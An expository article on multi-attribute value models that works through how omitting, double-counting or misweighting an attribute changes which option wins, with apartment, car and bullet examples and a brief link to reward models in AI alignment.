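# What Happens When a Value Model Leaves Out One Attribute

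## Value models and what it means to omit an attribute

A multi-attribute value model is a formula for comparing options that differ in several respects. A government choosing a site for an airport, for example, cares about cost, noise, safety and travel times, and usually no site is best on all of them. The model gives each site a number for each of these attributes and combines the numbers into a single score. Decision analysts build such models for public bodies and companies. If an attribute is forgotten, or left out because it is hard to measure, the site with the highest score may not be the best one. Decision analysts have studied for decades how much worse the chosen option may be. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to do what people want, have taken up the question more recently, because an AI system optimizes the objective it is trained on, even if that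 objective is incomplete.

### Objectives, attributes and scores

An objective is something the decision maker cares about, and an attribute is the quantity used to measure it. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, gives the example of a nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. Her objectives were to avoid shortages and to avoid waste. The attribute for shortages was the percentage of blood requested by doctors that the hospital did not have, and the attribute for waste was the percentage of blood that passed its legal lifetime of 21 days unused. Most models have more than two attributes. *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a British manual for civil servants, gives a typical range of six to twenty, and upwards of a hundred for a decision such as where to put a nuclear waste facility.

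The most common way to combine the attributes is to add them up. An additive value model has the form

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ = Σ wᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is the option's score on attribute i, from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best, and wᵢ is the weight of that attribute. The weights sum to 1, so V also runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a renter is choosing among four apartments based on rent, commuting time, floor area and quiet at night, with weights of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30 respectively. The table gives the measured level of each attribute, with its score in brackets.

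| Apartment | Rent per month | Commute | Floor area | Noise at night | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,550 (0.75) | 20 min (1.0) | 60 m² (0.5) | 60 dB (0) | 0.550 |
| B | $1,700 (0.5) | 35 min (0.5) | 75 m² (1.0) | 40 dB (1.0) | 0.700 |
| C | $1,400 (1.0) | 50 min (0) | 51 m² (0.2) | 45 dB (0.75) | 0.645 |
| D | $2,000 (0) | 26 min (0.8) | 45 m² (0) | 50 dB (0.5) | 0.310 |

For B the sum is 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.70, the highest of the four. The scores here follow a straight line between worst and best, but real scores often don't. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) gives the example of an emergency call centre, where going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points out of 100, but going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10.

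### Why a weight depends on the range

In this model, an attribute's weight depends on which options are available as well as on how much the renter cares about it. The renter's 0.40 for rent is the value of going from $2,000 to $1,400, as a share of the value of improving all four attributes from worst to best. Suppose the landlord withdraws apartment D. Rents now run from $1,400 to $1,700, so the swing from worst to best is half as large and worth half as much. D was also the smallest apartment, so the swing in floor area shrinks a little too. Once the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, rent has a weight of 0.26 and quiet has 0.38. Rent had the largest weight before and now has the same weight as commuting time, although the renter cares about each dollar as much as before.

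People find it hard to adjust an attribute's weight to its range. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments in which weights from direct ratings of importance did not change with the range. Weights from explicit comparisons of swings, or from tradeoffs, did change, though less than the theory requires. The recommended procedure is therefore swing weighting. The analyst asks people to imagine an option at its worst level on every attribute and say which attribute they would most want to raise to its best level, then which they would raise next and how much less they would want it.

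An attribute can thus matter a great deal and still deserve almost no weight. If every car on a shortlist is equally safe, safety cannot help anyone choose among them. Sarabando and Dias, in *Simple procedures of choice in multicriteria problems without precise information*, note that an analyst can discard an attribute on which all the options tie. This is sound for the current options, but *Multi-criteria analysis* advises care because options added later may differ on the discarded attribute.

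### When adding up is valid

Adding is legitimate only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that how much of one attribute a person would give up to gain some of another does not depend on the levels of the rest. If the renter would pay $100 a month to save ten minutes of commuting in a quiet apartment, the same trade must be acceptable in a loud one. Smith and Dyer (2021) state in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* that, with three or more attributes, an additive value function exists if and only if every group of attributes is independent of the others in this sense. The condition concerns preferences, not statistical correlation. For example, cars with better interiors cost more, but most people want a nice interior whatever the price and a low price whatever the interior. According to the Government Analysis Function, the warning sign in practice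 is a person who will not state a preference because "it depends" on something else.

Even when an additive function exists, the usual interview may not find it. Smith and Dyer construct a person for whom the value of a life is its quality, times the square root of its length, times a term for consumption. This passes the independence test because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. But if asked for the midpoint in value between a quality of 0.2 and a quality of 1.0, this person would naturally answer 0.6, while the midpoint in the additive function is 0.447. A model built on the natural answers can rank options wrongly. The standard interview therefore requires a further assumption, that an improvement on one attribute feels equally large whatever the levels of the others. Where value is a true product, a zero on any attribute makes the total value zero, so leaving an attribute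 out is a much more serious mistake than in a sum.

### Omission and redundancy

An omitted attribute is one that matters to the decision maker but is absent from the model. Its weight goes to zero, and the other weights grow in proportion until they sum to 1. If the renter forgets about quiet, which had a weight of 0.30, the remaining weights of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 become 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. Apartment A now scores 0.79, C 0.60, B 0.57 and D 0.23, so the renter signs the lease for A, which ranks third of four in the complete model. The order changes because the scores no longer include quiet; the rescaling multiplies every score by the same factor and cannot affect the order.

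*Multi-criteria analysis* gives a household example. The fictional Fred Jones wants a toaster that browns evenly and does not burn fingers, and he buys a Philips on his shopkeeper's advice. When his wife mentions a friend's toaster with a warming rack, Fred realizes that two criteria were too few. He returns the Philips and works through a fuller list with his family. On their eventual weights, the Philips scores 49 out of 100 and a Tefal scores 70. The warming rack doesn't contribute to this gap, since neither toaster has one. The Tefal gains 25 points, more than the whole gap, from its adjustable slot width, which Fred had also not considered. Its slightly lower price adds another 5, and its more serious drawbacks subtract 9. The missing attribute that alerts someone to an incomplete list may therefore not be the one that most affects the scores.

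The opposite mistake is to include a redundant attribute, one that wholly or partly repeats what another attribute already counts. In *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, Abbas (2010) gives the example of buying a house. A buyer who already counts total cost should not also count maintenance, because maintenance is part of the total. To test for redundancy, the buyer can imagine two houses that have the same total cost and differ only in how much maintenance they need. Maintenance is redundant if the buyer is indifferent between them, but it is a separate attribute if the buyer takes pride in a house that needs little upkeep.

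A redundant attribute inflates the weight of whatever it duplicates. Suppose the renter's model already gives commuting time a weight of 0.20, and the renter adds distance to the office, which rises and falls with commuting time, at the same weight. After rescaling, the commute has a third of the total weight when it should have a fifth. B still wins, but its lead over A shrinks from 0.15 to 0.04. If the renter counts the commute a third time by adding the number of train stops at the same weight, A comes out ahead.

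### Errors that resemble omission

Leaving an attribute out is the extreme case of giving it the wrong weight, because its weight is then zero. The renter left out quiet, so no amount of noise counted against an apartment. If the renter had given quiet a weight of 0.05, a loud enough apartment would still have lost because of its noise.

Random errors raise an apartment's score about as often as they lower it, and repeated questions or readings reduce them. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulates such errors in weights that are right on average, and a faulty decibel meter would err in much the same way. Leaving noise out of the model, by contrast, always favours the loud apartments, and measuring the rent more carefully does not correct this.

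A model can also include an attribute whose level is unknown for one of the options. Kivetz and Simonson (2000), in *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice*, studied this with about 3,000 people, recruited at an airport and a science museum, who chose between pairs of health clubs, computers and other things. In the basic design, one attribute was known for both options in a pair, and each option had another attribute that was known only for it. People relied on the shared attribute enough to produce circular preferences, with club A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. That is a serious distortion, but the respondents could see that information might be missing, whereas a table that omits an attribute altogether has no empty cell to show the gap.

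### Measuring the damage

Analysts use two numbers to measure how much an imperfect model worsens decisions. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the imperfect model picks the same best option as the complete model. Lakmayer and Danielson (2025), in *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*, compute it by generating many random decisions and counting the matches. Value loss is the complete model's score for its own best option minus its score for the option that the imperfect model picks. Sarabando and Dias calculate it as Barron and Barrett (1996) do in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*.

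The renter could forget any one of the four attributes:

| Forgotten attribute | Weight | Apartment chosen | Value loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 0.40 | B | 0 |
| Quiet | 0.30 | A | 0.150 |
| Commute | 0.20 | C | 0.055 |
| Floor area | 0.10 | C | 0.055 |

The hit rate is one in four and the average loss is 0.065. In this example, the renter could have left out the attribute with the largest weight without any loss, because B still wins on the others. Four invented cases cannot establish a general rule, but they show that an attribute's weight alone does not determine how much is lost by omitting it, even though simple algebra puts an upper limit on the loss when the list of options is fixed.

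The hit rate can also stay almost the same while the worst loss changes a lot. Sarabando and Dias ran 5,000 random decisions for each size of problem, giving the simulated analyst only rankings of the weights, of the options on each attribute, and of the gaps between neighbouring options, instead of exact numbers. With five attributes and five options, the hit rate was 83% and the worst miss lost 0.49, about half the scale. With fifteen of each, the hit rate was 81%, but the worst miss lost only 0.19. The analyst had imprecise information about every attribute and omitted none, but the hit rate doesn't measure the size of the misses when an attribute is omitted either.

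Value loss is also limited because it compares the outcome only with the best attainable one, and a person may care more about whether they are better off than before. We also need two other baselines, the starting point and the worst attainable outcome. Suppose the renter's present flat would score 0.45 on the same scales. Moving to A, at 0.55, is worse than moving to B but better than staying. Degradation is graceful when, as here, the outcome is worse than the best attainable one but better than the starting point. It is catastrophic when the outcome is far below the starting point and near the worst attainable one. Many outcomes fall between the two. If the present flat scored 0.60, for example, moving to A would leave the renter worse off, but not catastrophically so.

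In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use a mathematical model in which an AI system starts from the world as it is and keeps changing it. They ask whether the person it works for ends up worse off than at the start. Each attribute in the model has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.

### From a list of options to a search

In many AI systems, the value model is a reward model, a neural network trained on judgments, typically from people who compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The network learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer that people preferred. Developers then use those scores to train another model, whose answers shift towards whatever scores well. Nobody writes down a list of attributes or weights. If the judges could not see some quality of an answer, or did not notice it, the reward model may leave it out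 without anyone having decided to omit it.

Something similar to double counting can also occur. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses rewards learned from human choices, which reflect both what people want for its own sake and what they want as a means to it, much like the house buyer's total cost and maintenance. In the paper's small central example, even slightly confusing the two makes the system that optimizes the learned reward perform very badly.

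The other difference is where the options come from. The renter's analyst compares four apartments that already exist. An AI system may search a vast number of possibilities or create new ones, limited only by the feasible set, which is every option it can reach. Suppose the renter asks such a system for a cheap, large apartment near the office, and it finds 75 square metres, 20 minutes away, for $1,400, directly above a nightclub, with 90 decibels in the bedroom. The model without noise gives this apartment a perfect 1.0. To score it on the complete model, the analyst has to extend the noise scale below zero, which the Government Analysis Function permits for options outside the original range. If each extra decibel lowers the noise score by as much as before, 90 decibels scores −1.5, and V is 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.45 = 0.25. That is worse than the renter's present flat and all four apartments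 on the original list. The noise may well be why the rent is so low, in which case a wider search for bargains will keep finding apartments like this one.

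## The loss from one missing attribute when choosing from a fixed list

A renter choosing among the four original apartments cannot pick the one above the nightclub, because it is not on the list. For any fixed list, a few lines of algebra give the largest loss that omitting an attribute can cause and the weight the attribute must have before the omission changes the choice.

### The most that can be lost

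Let k be the missing attribute and w its weight in the complete model. Let U be an option's score in the incomplete model, whose weights again sum to 1. The complete score is then

V = w·vₖ + (1 − w)·U

Suppose the incomplete model picks option c, while option b is truly the best. The value loss is

V(b) − V(c) = w·[vₖ(b) − vₖ(c)] − (1 − w)·[U(c) − U(b)]

Option c has the highest U on the list, so the last bracket cannot be negative, and subtracting it cannot increase the loss. So the loss is at most w times the gap between b and c on the missing attribute. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the gap is at most 1 and the loss is at most w.

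When the renter forgets quiet, B is the best option but the incomplete model picks A. B scores 1 on quiet and A scores 0, so the limit on the loss is the full weight of 0.30. The actual loss is half that because A is better on the other three attributes. A's incomplete score is 0.786 and B's is 0.571, a lead of 0.214 for A, so the loss is 0.30 × 1 − 0.70 × 0.214 = 0.15. When the renter forgets floor area, which has a weight of 0.10, B and C differ by 0.8 on that attribute, so the limit is 0.08 and the actual loss is 0.055. The loss reaches the limit only if the two options tie on everything the model includes.

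The same steps show that when several attributes are missing, the loss is at most the sum of each one's weight times its gap. An analyst who suspects that something is missing but cannot measure it can still use this limit. If everything left out would together deserve a weight of 0.05, the chosen option is at most 0.05 worse than the best on the list.

### When the choice changes

Leaving an attribute out does no harm unless it changes which option wins. Let D be the lead of the incomplete model's favourite over some rival, and d the rival's advantage on the missing attribute. The rival is truly better when w·d is greater than (1 − w)·D, which rearranges to

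w > D / (D + d)

Apartment B has D = 0.214 and d = 1, so it overtakes A once quiet has a weight above 0.176. C has D = 0.186 and d = 0.75, so it overtakes A once the weight is above 0.20. The analyst can also find a safe weight without knowing anything about the missing attribute. The runner-up, C, trails A by 0.186 and d is never more than 1, so no attribute with a weight below 0.186 / 1.186 = 0.157 could have displaced A.

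*Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement* (Newman, 1976) reports how the Automobile Club of Southern California rated 24 cars on eleven attributes, such as fuel economy and crashworthiness. The club left price out of the points and considered it separately. A Volvo 164E came first, with 68 of a possible 88 points, and cost $8,567. A Volkswagen Dasher had 61 points and cost $5,280. If a buyer scores price on a straight line from 0 for the most expensive car on the list ($13,078) to 1 for the cheapest ($4,127), the Dasher's advantage on price is 0.367. The Volvo's lead on points is 7/88, or 0.080. The Dasher is the better buy if price deserves a weight above 0.18, and many buyers would give it more. When the club ranked the cars by price per point, the Volvo came twentieth.

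### Why the limit holds only for one list

The weight w depends on the range of the options, so it applies only to a particular list. Adding the nightclub apartment to the four others widens the noise range from 40–60 decibels to 40–90. The new range is 2.5 times as wide, so on the old scale it is worth 0.75 instead of 0.30. The other ranges stay the same, so after rescaling, quiet has a weight of 0.75 / 1.45 = 0.52. The renter who forgets quiet now picks the nightclub apartment and, on the old scale, loses 0.45 compared with B, which exceeds the original list's limit of 0.30.

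If the range on the missing attribute becomes s times as wide, the attribute's weight rises from w to sw / (sw + 1 − w). For quiet, a range ten times as wide would give a weight of 0.81. The weight approaches 1 as the range grows, so an optimizer that creates new options can widen the range until the limit on the loss rules out almost nothing.

An attribute can look safe to omit when the options on a short list differ little on it. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, re-analysed a comparison of six hypothetical sites for nuclear waste. One attribute was the distance to the nearest point used by the public, on a scale from 0 to 160 km, but the six sites covered only 22.5% of that range. Stillwell and Edwards reduced the weight on distance to match, and after rescaling it came to 0.088. If more sites were added that covered the full range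 of distance without widening the range on any other attribute, the weight on distance would be about 0.30. An analyst who had dropped distance based on the first six sites would then risk a loss more than three times as large.

### How closely the two scores agree

The limit describes the worst case. The usual loss depends on whether options that do well on the included attributes also tend to do well on the missing one. Correlation measures this agreement on a scale from 1, when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, to −1, when one rises exactly as the other falls.

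Take n attributes with equal weights and equal spread, and let every pair have the same correlation r. Set the variance of each attribute to 1. The sum of all n attributes has variance n[1 + (n − 1)r]. The sum without the missing one has variance (n − 1)[1 + (n − 2)r]. To find the covariance of the two sums, note that each included attribute has covariance 1 with itself and r with each of the n − 1 others. There are n − 1 included attributes, so the total is (n − 1)[1 + (n − 1)r]. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

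correlation = √{ (n − 1)[1 + (n − 1)r] / ( n[1 + (n − 2)r] ) }

With five attributes, this is 0.98 when r is 0.5, 0.89 when r is 0, and 0.63 when r is −0.2. If the attributes rise together, the four that remain carry much of the information in the fifth. If they conflict, a high score on the four is a sign that the fifth is low.

When scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the correlation also equals the share of the attainable gain that the incomplete model keeps on average. The gain is the improvement over picking at random. An option whose incomplete score is z standard deviations above average has a complete score that is, on average, z times the correlation standard deviations above average. The best of ten random options is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a thousand about 3.24. These figures are the same for both scores, so they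 cancel out, and the share doesn't depend on the number of options.

The next table gives the average gains for ten options and five attributes, in standard deviations of a single attribute.

| r | Correlation | Gain with complete model | Gain with incomplete model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 5.96 | 5.84 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 3.44 | 3.08 | 0.36 |
| −0.2 | 0.63 | 1.54 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
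| −0.24 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

The loss grows as the attributes begin to conflict, but it falls in the last row, even though the correlation has almost halved. With five attributes, r cannot go below −0.25. Near that limit, an option's gains on one attribute are offset by losses on the others, so all the complete scores are nearly equal and a bad choice loses little.

As the list gets longer, the share of value kept stays the same, but the loss grows. With uncorrelated attributes, the loss rises from 0.36 for ten options to 0.77 for a thousand, even though the chosen option also gets better.

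### When a random pick would be better

With unequal weights or unequal correlations, an incomplete model can do worse than chance. Let I be the included part of the complete score, which is the sum of the included attributes at their original weights. The covariance between the complete score and I is the variance of I plus w times the covariance of I with the missing attribute. It is negative when

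w × (−covariance of vₖ with I) > variance of I

Options with higher incomplete scores then have lower complete scores on average. The condition cannot hold in the equal-weight case above, because the covariance there is never negative. It requires a missing attribute that is strongly negatively correlated with the others, and options that differ little on those other attributes.

The renter gets into this position if the landlord withdraws apartment D. On the original scales, the included parts for A, B and C are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.42, and their scores for quiet are 0, 1 and 0.75. The left-hand side of the condition is 0.0084 and the right-hand side is 0.0044, so the condition holds. Without quiet, the model ranks the apartments A, C, B, the reverse of the true order. It picks A, which has a true value of 0.55, while a random pick would average 0.63. With D on the list the condition fails,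 because D is so poor on the included attributes that the incomplete model correctly ranks it last.

### The flat maximum

A series of results from the 1970s seems much more reassuring, because in them the choice of weights hardly matters. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a test that Dawes and Corrigan ran in 1974. They took several prediction problems, such as forecasting the first-year grades of graduate students at Illinois from ten pieces of information. They gave each variable a random weight with the correct sign, and repeated this 10,000 times per problem. For the Illinois students, the random models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.51 with the actual grades, and a model with equal weights reached 0.60. Weights estimated from data reached 0.57 when applied to fresh cases, and people who judged the same information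 reached 0.33.

Dawes takes the explanation, a "flat maximum", from von Winterfeldt and Edwards, who argued in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (1973) that such maxima are inevitably quite flat. If performance is plotted against a weight, the curve is level at its peak, so a small step away from the best weight lowers performance very little. Wainer works this out for a single predictor in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976). The share of variance lost equals the square of the error in the weight, so using 0.8 where 0.9 is correct loses only 1%. Wainer extends the argument to many predictors and concludes that equal weights are nearly always good enough for prediction. Equal weights also have two practical advantages, which Wainer credits to Einhorn and Hogarth. Nobody has to estimate them from data, and unusual cases cannot distort them.

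Wainer requires that high values be good on every variable, or bad on every variable, and that the variables correlate positively. Fischer (1972), in *Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities*, had tested uncorrelated attributes by scoring 1,000 random options with steep, mild and equal weights. With five attributes, the steep weights were 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1, and the mild weights were 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. Scores from these two sets correlated at 0.97. Scores from equal weights correlated at 0.87 with the mild set's scores but only 0.74 with the steep set's. Fischer concluded that gross errors in the weights would seriously bias the results.

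Omitting an attribute can be a gross error of this kind. When attributes are uncorrelated and equally spread, the correlation between the full model and the model missing one attribute is the square root of the share of variance that remains. Each attribute contributes to the variance in proportion to the square of its weight. Dropping the last attribute from Fischer's steep set therefore has almost no effect, but dropping the first reduces the correlation to 0.57, which is worse than keeping all five attributes and weighting them equally.

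The flat maximum is thus mainly a result about attributes that are already in the model. Dawes and Corrigan's random draws sometimes gave a variable almost no weight, but their figures average over many draws in which it had plenty. Dawes says people still have to choose the variables, and repeats the 1974 conclusion that "the whole trick is to know what variables to look at". Barron and Barrett later found that weights based only on a ranking of the attributes are surprisingly good at finding the best option, but this method still requires people to identify the attributes first.

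### Why the remaining options conflict

McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, accepts the mathematics of equal weights but objects to using them for decisions. A prediction model has to do well across all the cases, whereas a decision model has to find one good option. An option is dominated, and can be ruled out, if another is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Among the options that remain, one that is better than another on some attribute must be worse on a different one. With two attributes, the ranking on one is exactly the reverse of the ranking on the other. So even if attributes correlate positively across all the options, they tend to conflict among those that remain, which violates Wainer's second condition.

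Stillwell and Edwards show this with eight imaginary cars, each scored at random from 0 to 100 on four attributes. All the correlations between attributes are positive. Four cars are dominated, and removing them leaves these:

| Car | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 77 | 99 | 96 |
| 3 | 89 | 85 | 28 | 63 |
| 7 | 2 | 81 | 29 | 0 |
| 8 | 5 | 91 | 0 | 0 |

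The correlation between attributes 2 and 3 drops from 0.06 to −0.89. Suppose the buyer's true weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, so that car 3 is best with 78.7 points and car 2 is second with 65.1. Car 2 scores highest under equal weights, but it is 17.3% worse than car 3 by the true weights, even though the two sets of scores correlate 0.90 across the four cars.

In the same example, if the buyer forgets attribute 1, car 2 wins and the loss is the same 13.6 points, within the limit of 0.4 × (89 − 37) = 20.8. If the buyer forgets attribute 2, which has the same weight, car 3 still wins and nothing is lost. The results differ because the two leading cars are 52 points apart on attribute 1 but only 8 apart on attribute 2.

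David Seaver found the effect on a larger scale in an unpublished 1973 simulation, which Stillwell and Edwards report. Across 1,000 options with five attributes, scores from steep weights correlated 0.75 with scores from equal weights. Among the 100 nondominated options, the correlation was 0.51. When Seaver reversed the order of the steep weights, the new scores correlated 0.16 with the original scores across all the options and −0.27 among the nondominated ones.

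Removing dominated options lowers these correlations, but the renter or car buyer still makes the same choice and suffers the same loss. If one option dominates another on the full set of attributes, it is also at least as good on any smaller set, so, ties aside, neither the complete nor the incomplete model would rank the dominated option first. The correlation on the full list was high partly because the two models gave similar scores to options that nobody would choose.

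### What a low correlation costs

Dawes defends correlation as a measure because most social decisions involve picking the better options from a set, and correlation reflects ranks well. McClelland argues that when people choose only one option, the right measure is its true value as a share of the best available option's true value.

A model's scores can correlate weakly with the true scores even when the option it selects is nearly as good as the best one. McClelland considers a long list of options with two attributes, arranged along a quarter circle so that v₁² + v₂² = 1. The attributes correlate −0.93. If the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the best option scores 0.95 on the first attribute and 0.32 on the second, for a total of 0.79. With equal weights, the chosen option scores 0.71 on both attributes, so its true value is 0.71. This is about 90% of the best option's value, although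 scores from equal weights account for only 12.4% of the variance in the true scores, a correlation of about 0.35.

Part of the difference comes from the baseline. McClelland counts from zero, but no option on the curve is worth less than 0.25, and a random one averages about 0.67. Measured from that average, equal weights achieve about a third of the attainable gain, which is close to what one would expect from the correlation. Most options on the curve are good, so a buyer who uses equal weights loses little compared with choosing the best option, even though they gain little over picking at random.

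On the same curve, leaving out one attribute can lose little of the value or most of it, depending on which attribute is left out. A model that leaves out the second attribute picks the option that has 1 on the first attribute and 0 on the second. That option is worth 0.75, or 95% of the maximum, which is better than equal weights did with both attributes. A model that leaves out the first attribute picks the option with 0 on the first and 1 on the second, which is worth 0.25, or 32% of the maximum.

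McClelland's correlations are lowest where it matters little which option is chosen. If all pairs of k attributes have the same correlation, it cannot be below −1/(k − 1), and in McClelland's simulations the average among nondominated options was usually close to this minimum. The same was true of six budgets that a Massachusetts school board considered for four teaching programmes, where the average correlation was −0.33. The total budget was fixed, so more for one programme meant less for the others. If every dollar had been equally valuable in all four programmes, all six budgets would have been equally good. A board that forgot about science would have favoured the budget with the least for science, but it would have lost nothing by choosing it.

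Dawes and McClelland draw different lessons from a real choice that also illustrates the flip condition. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping a person from firing back, while opponents feared worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked experts to rate 80 bullets, weighted the two goals equally, and found a bullet that beat the existing one on both. The city adopted it. Dawes sees this as a success for equal weights and adds that only eight bullets were not dominated, so any set of weights would have led to one of those eight. McClelland, who had analysed the same ratings a year before Dawes's article, found that the choice among the eight matters. Only three bullets could rank first under an additive model, with scores for stopping and for low injury of (0, 1), (0.28, 0.86) and (1, 0). The middle one ranks first under equal weights. If the correct weight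 for stopping were 0.7, that bullet would have only 65% of the value of the best one.

A model that left out injury would rank the third bullet first, although it is the worst for injury as well as the best at stopping. It leads the middle bullet by 0.72, but the middle bullet is better on injury by 0.86, so the choice is wrong if injury's true weight is above 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.86) = 0.46. If the true weight is 0.6, the third bullet has 64% of the value of the best bullet. The policymakers also cared about harm to bystanders, but the experts' ratings for that were almost perfectly correlated with their ratings for injury. Leaving out harm to bystanders would have done little damage as long as its weight was added to injury's.

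Equal weights and omission can even be dangerous in opposite situations. Suppose the true weights of the two attributes are equal. If the options lie on a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), each is worth 0.5 and leaving out an attribute loses nothing. On the quarter circle, the best option is worth 0.71 and the incomplete model's pick is worth 0.5, a loss of 29%. McClelland's gentlest tradeoff is the curve v₁⁸ + v₂⁸ = 1, which includes an option with 0.92 on both attributes. Equal weights are safest there, achieving at least 91.7% of the maximum whatever the true weights. But a model that leaves out the second attribute loses 45%, because it picks the option with 1 and 0 even though another has 0.99 and 0.73.

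## Simulations and re-analyses of real decision models

When options lie along a smooth line or curve, the loss from leaving out an attribute can range from zero to two-thirds of the best option's value. Real options are seldom arranged this way. To study the loss in other cases, researchers take a model whose attributes they know, delete some of them, and compare the new recommendation with the old one.

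In their textbook on decisions with multiple objectives, Keeney and Raiffa proposed much the same test for a single objective, which is to ask the decision maker whether the best course of action could change if that objective were left out. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues (2019), in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, suspect that few analysts use this test because the question is hard to answer in one's head. In a deletion study, the analyst calculates the answer instead.

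### How a deletion study works

In a simulation, a computer draws random scores for a set of options and random weights for their attributes, and the researcher treats the resulting ranking as the decision maker's true preferences. The program then removes one or more attributes, rescales the remaining weights and records which option comes first. Repeating this many times gives a hit rate and an average value loss. A re-analysis follows the same steps but uses scores and weights from a real decision.

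Some studies also compare the two rankings from top to bottom. A common measure is the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The renter's complete model ranks the four apartments B, C, A, D. Forgetting one attribute gives these results:

| Forgotten attribute | Order without it | Rank correlation | Value loss |
|---|---|---|---|
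| Rent | B, D, A, C | 0.2 | 0 |
| Quiet | A, C, B, D | 0.2 | 0.150 |
| Commute | C, B, A, D | 0.8 | 0.055 |
| Floor area | C, B, A, D | 0.8 | 0.055 |

Leaving out rent changes the ranking as much as leaving out quiet does, but it causes no loss because B still ranks first. Leaving out floor area swaps only the top two options, but this causes a loss of 0.055 because it changes which option ranks first.

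The researcher also has to decide where the deleted weight goes. Large models usually arrange their objectives in a hierarchy, with narrower goals grouped under a few broad ones. Marttunen and colleagues spread the deleted weight across the whole hierarchy, but a researcher could also keep it within the same branch. Suppose the renter has a branch for comfort, worth 0.40, made up of quiet (0.30) and floor area (0.10). If the model omits quiet but comfort keeps its 0.40, the weight on floor area rises to 0.40, and A and B tie at 0.70. If the weight is spread across all the remaining attributes, A beats B by 0.79 to 0.57. Keeping the weight within the branch is closer to what happens when someone weights the broad goals first and then forgets quiet while dividing up comfort. Two studies of the same decision could report different hit rates because they moved the weight differently.

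### Simulated decisions

Work on this question goes back to the 1980s. Kleinmuntz wrote a working paper in 1982 on how sensitive linear models are to the formulation of their attributes, and also worked with Barron on the completeness of attribute lists. *Limits and extensions of equal weights in additive multiattribute models* (Barron, 1988) cites Barron's 1987 article on how missing attributes influence the selection of a best option. In *Incomplete objectives in decision making*, Abdeen, Methling and von Nitzsch (2024) studied how omitting objectives affects the identification of the most promising alternative.

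Stewart (1996) simulated people choosing among nondominated options. Each simulated person had consistent long-run goals that an additive model could represent exactly, given an ideal set of criteria. Stewart then omitted criteria, confounded them with one another, or had the person answer inconsistently. The additive models still identified the ideal preference order well, provided that these flaws were moderate and the analyst put enough effort into modelling how the value of an improvement changes with the level already reached. The test was fairly demanding because the attributes of nondominated options tend to conflict.

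The renter's apartments show how the second condition can matter. Suppose the renter values cutting the commute from 50 minutes to 35 much more than cutting it from 35 to 20, so that B's 35-minute commute should score 0.8 instead of 0.5. B's true value is then 0.76, and C's is still 0.645. A renter who forgets floor area still picks B and loses nothing if the commuting curve is right, but picks C and loses 0.115 if commuting is scored on a straight line. When the first improvements matter most, a straight line underrates options that are decent on everything, as it does B here.

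Stewart also identified shifts in people's reference points as potentially one of the most sensitive areas. A reference point is the level from which someone judges an outcome to be a gain or a loss, and it can change with the type of question. The renter might pay $200 more a month to go from 60 decibels to 40, but want $450 off the rent to accept the reverse. The $600 range in rent has a weight of 0.40, so the second answer gives quiet its original weight of 0.30. The first gives it 0.133, and after rescaling, A beats B by 0.55 to 0.53. The wording of the question has caused the same error as leaving out quiet, even though the model includes every attribute.

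In *Comparing the predictive validity of alternatively assessed multi-attribute preference models* (1996), Fry, Rinks and Ringuest simulated several ways of building a preference model when relevant attributes were missing and people's answers contained errors. They found that the quality of the predictions depended on the procedure for eliciting preferences.

A calculation shows one way the procedure can matter. Suppose a renter's true weights are 0.3 for rent, 0.2 for commuting and 0.5 for quiet, and all three attributes have the same spread. Cheap apartments tend to be noisy, so the scores for rent and quiet correlate −0.8, while commuting time is unrelated to either. The analyst omits quiet. If the analyst asks for the two remaining weights directly, the renter gives them in a 3 to 2 ratio, and the model's scores correlate only 0.07 with scores based on all three attributes.

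The analyst could instead ask the renter to visit many apartments and rate each one as a whole, then estimate the weights from the ratings. The renter's dislike of noise now affects the weight on rent, which becomes 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.1. With a weight of 0.2 for commuting, the correlation with the complete scores rises to 0.60. The model predicts much better, but only because it counts a high rent as an advantage, so it will mislead the renter when a quiet apartment is available at a low rent. People may also find it harder to rate whole apartments consistently than to answer questions about one attribute at a time, in which case response error would reduce the benefit.

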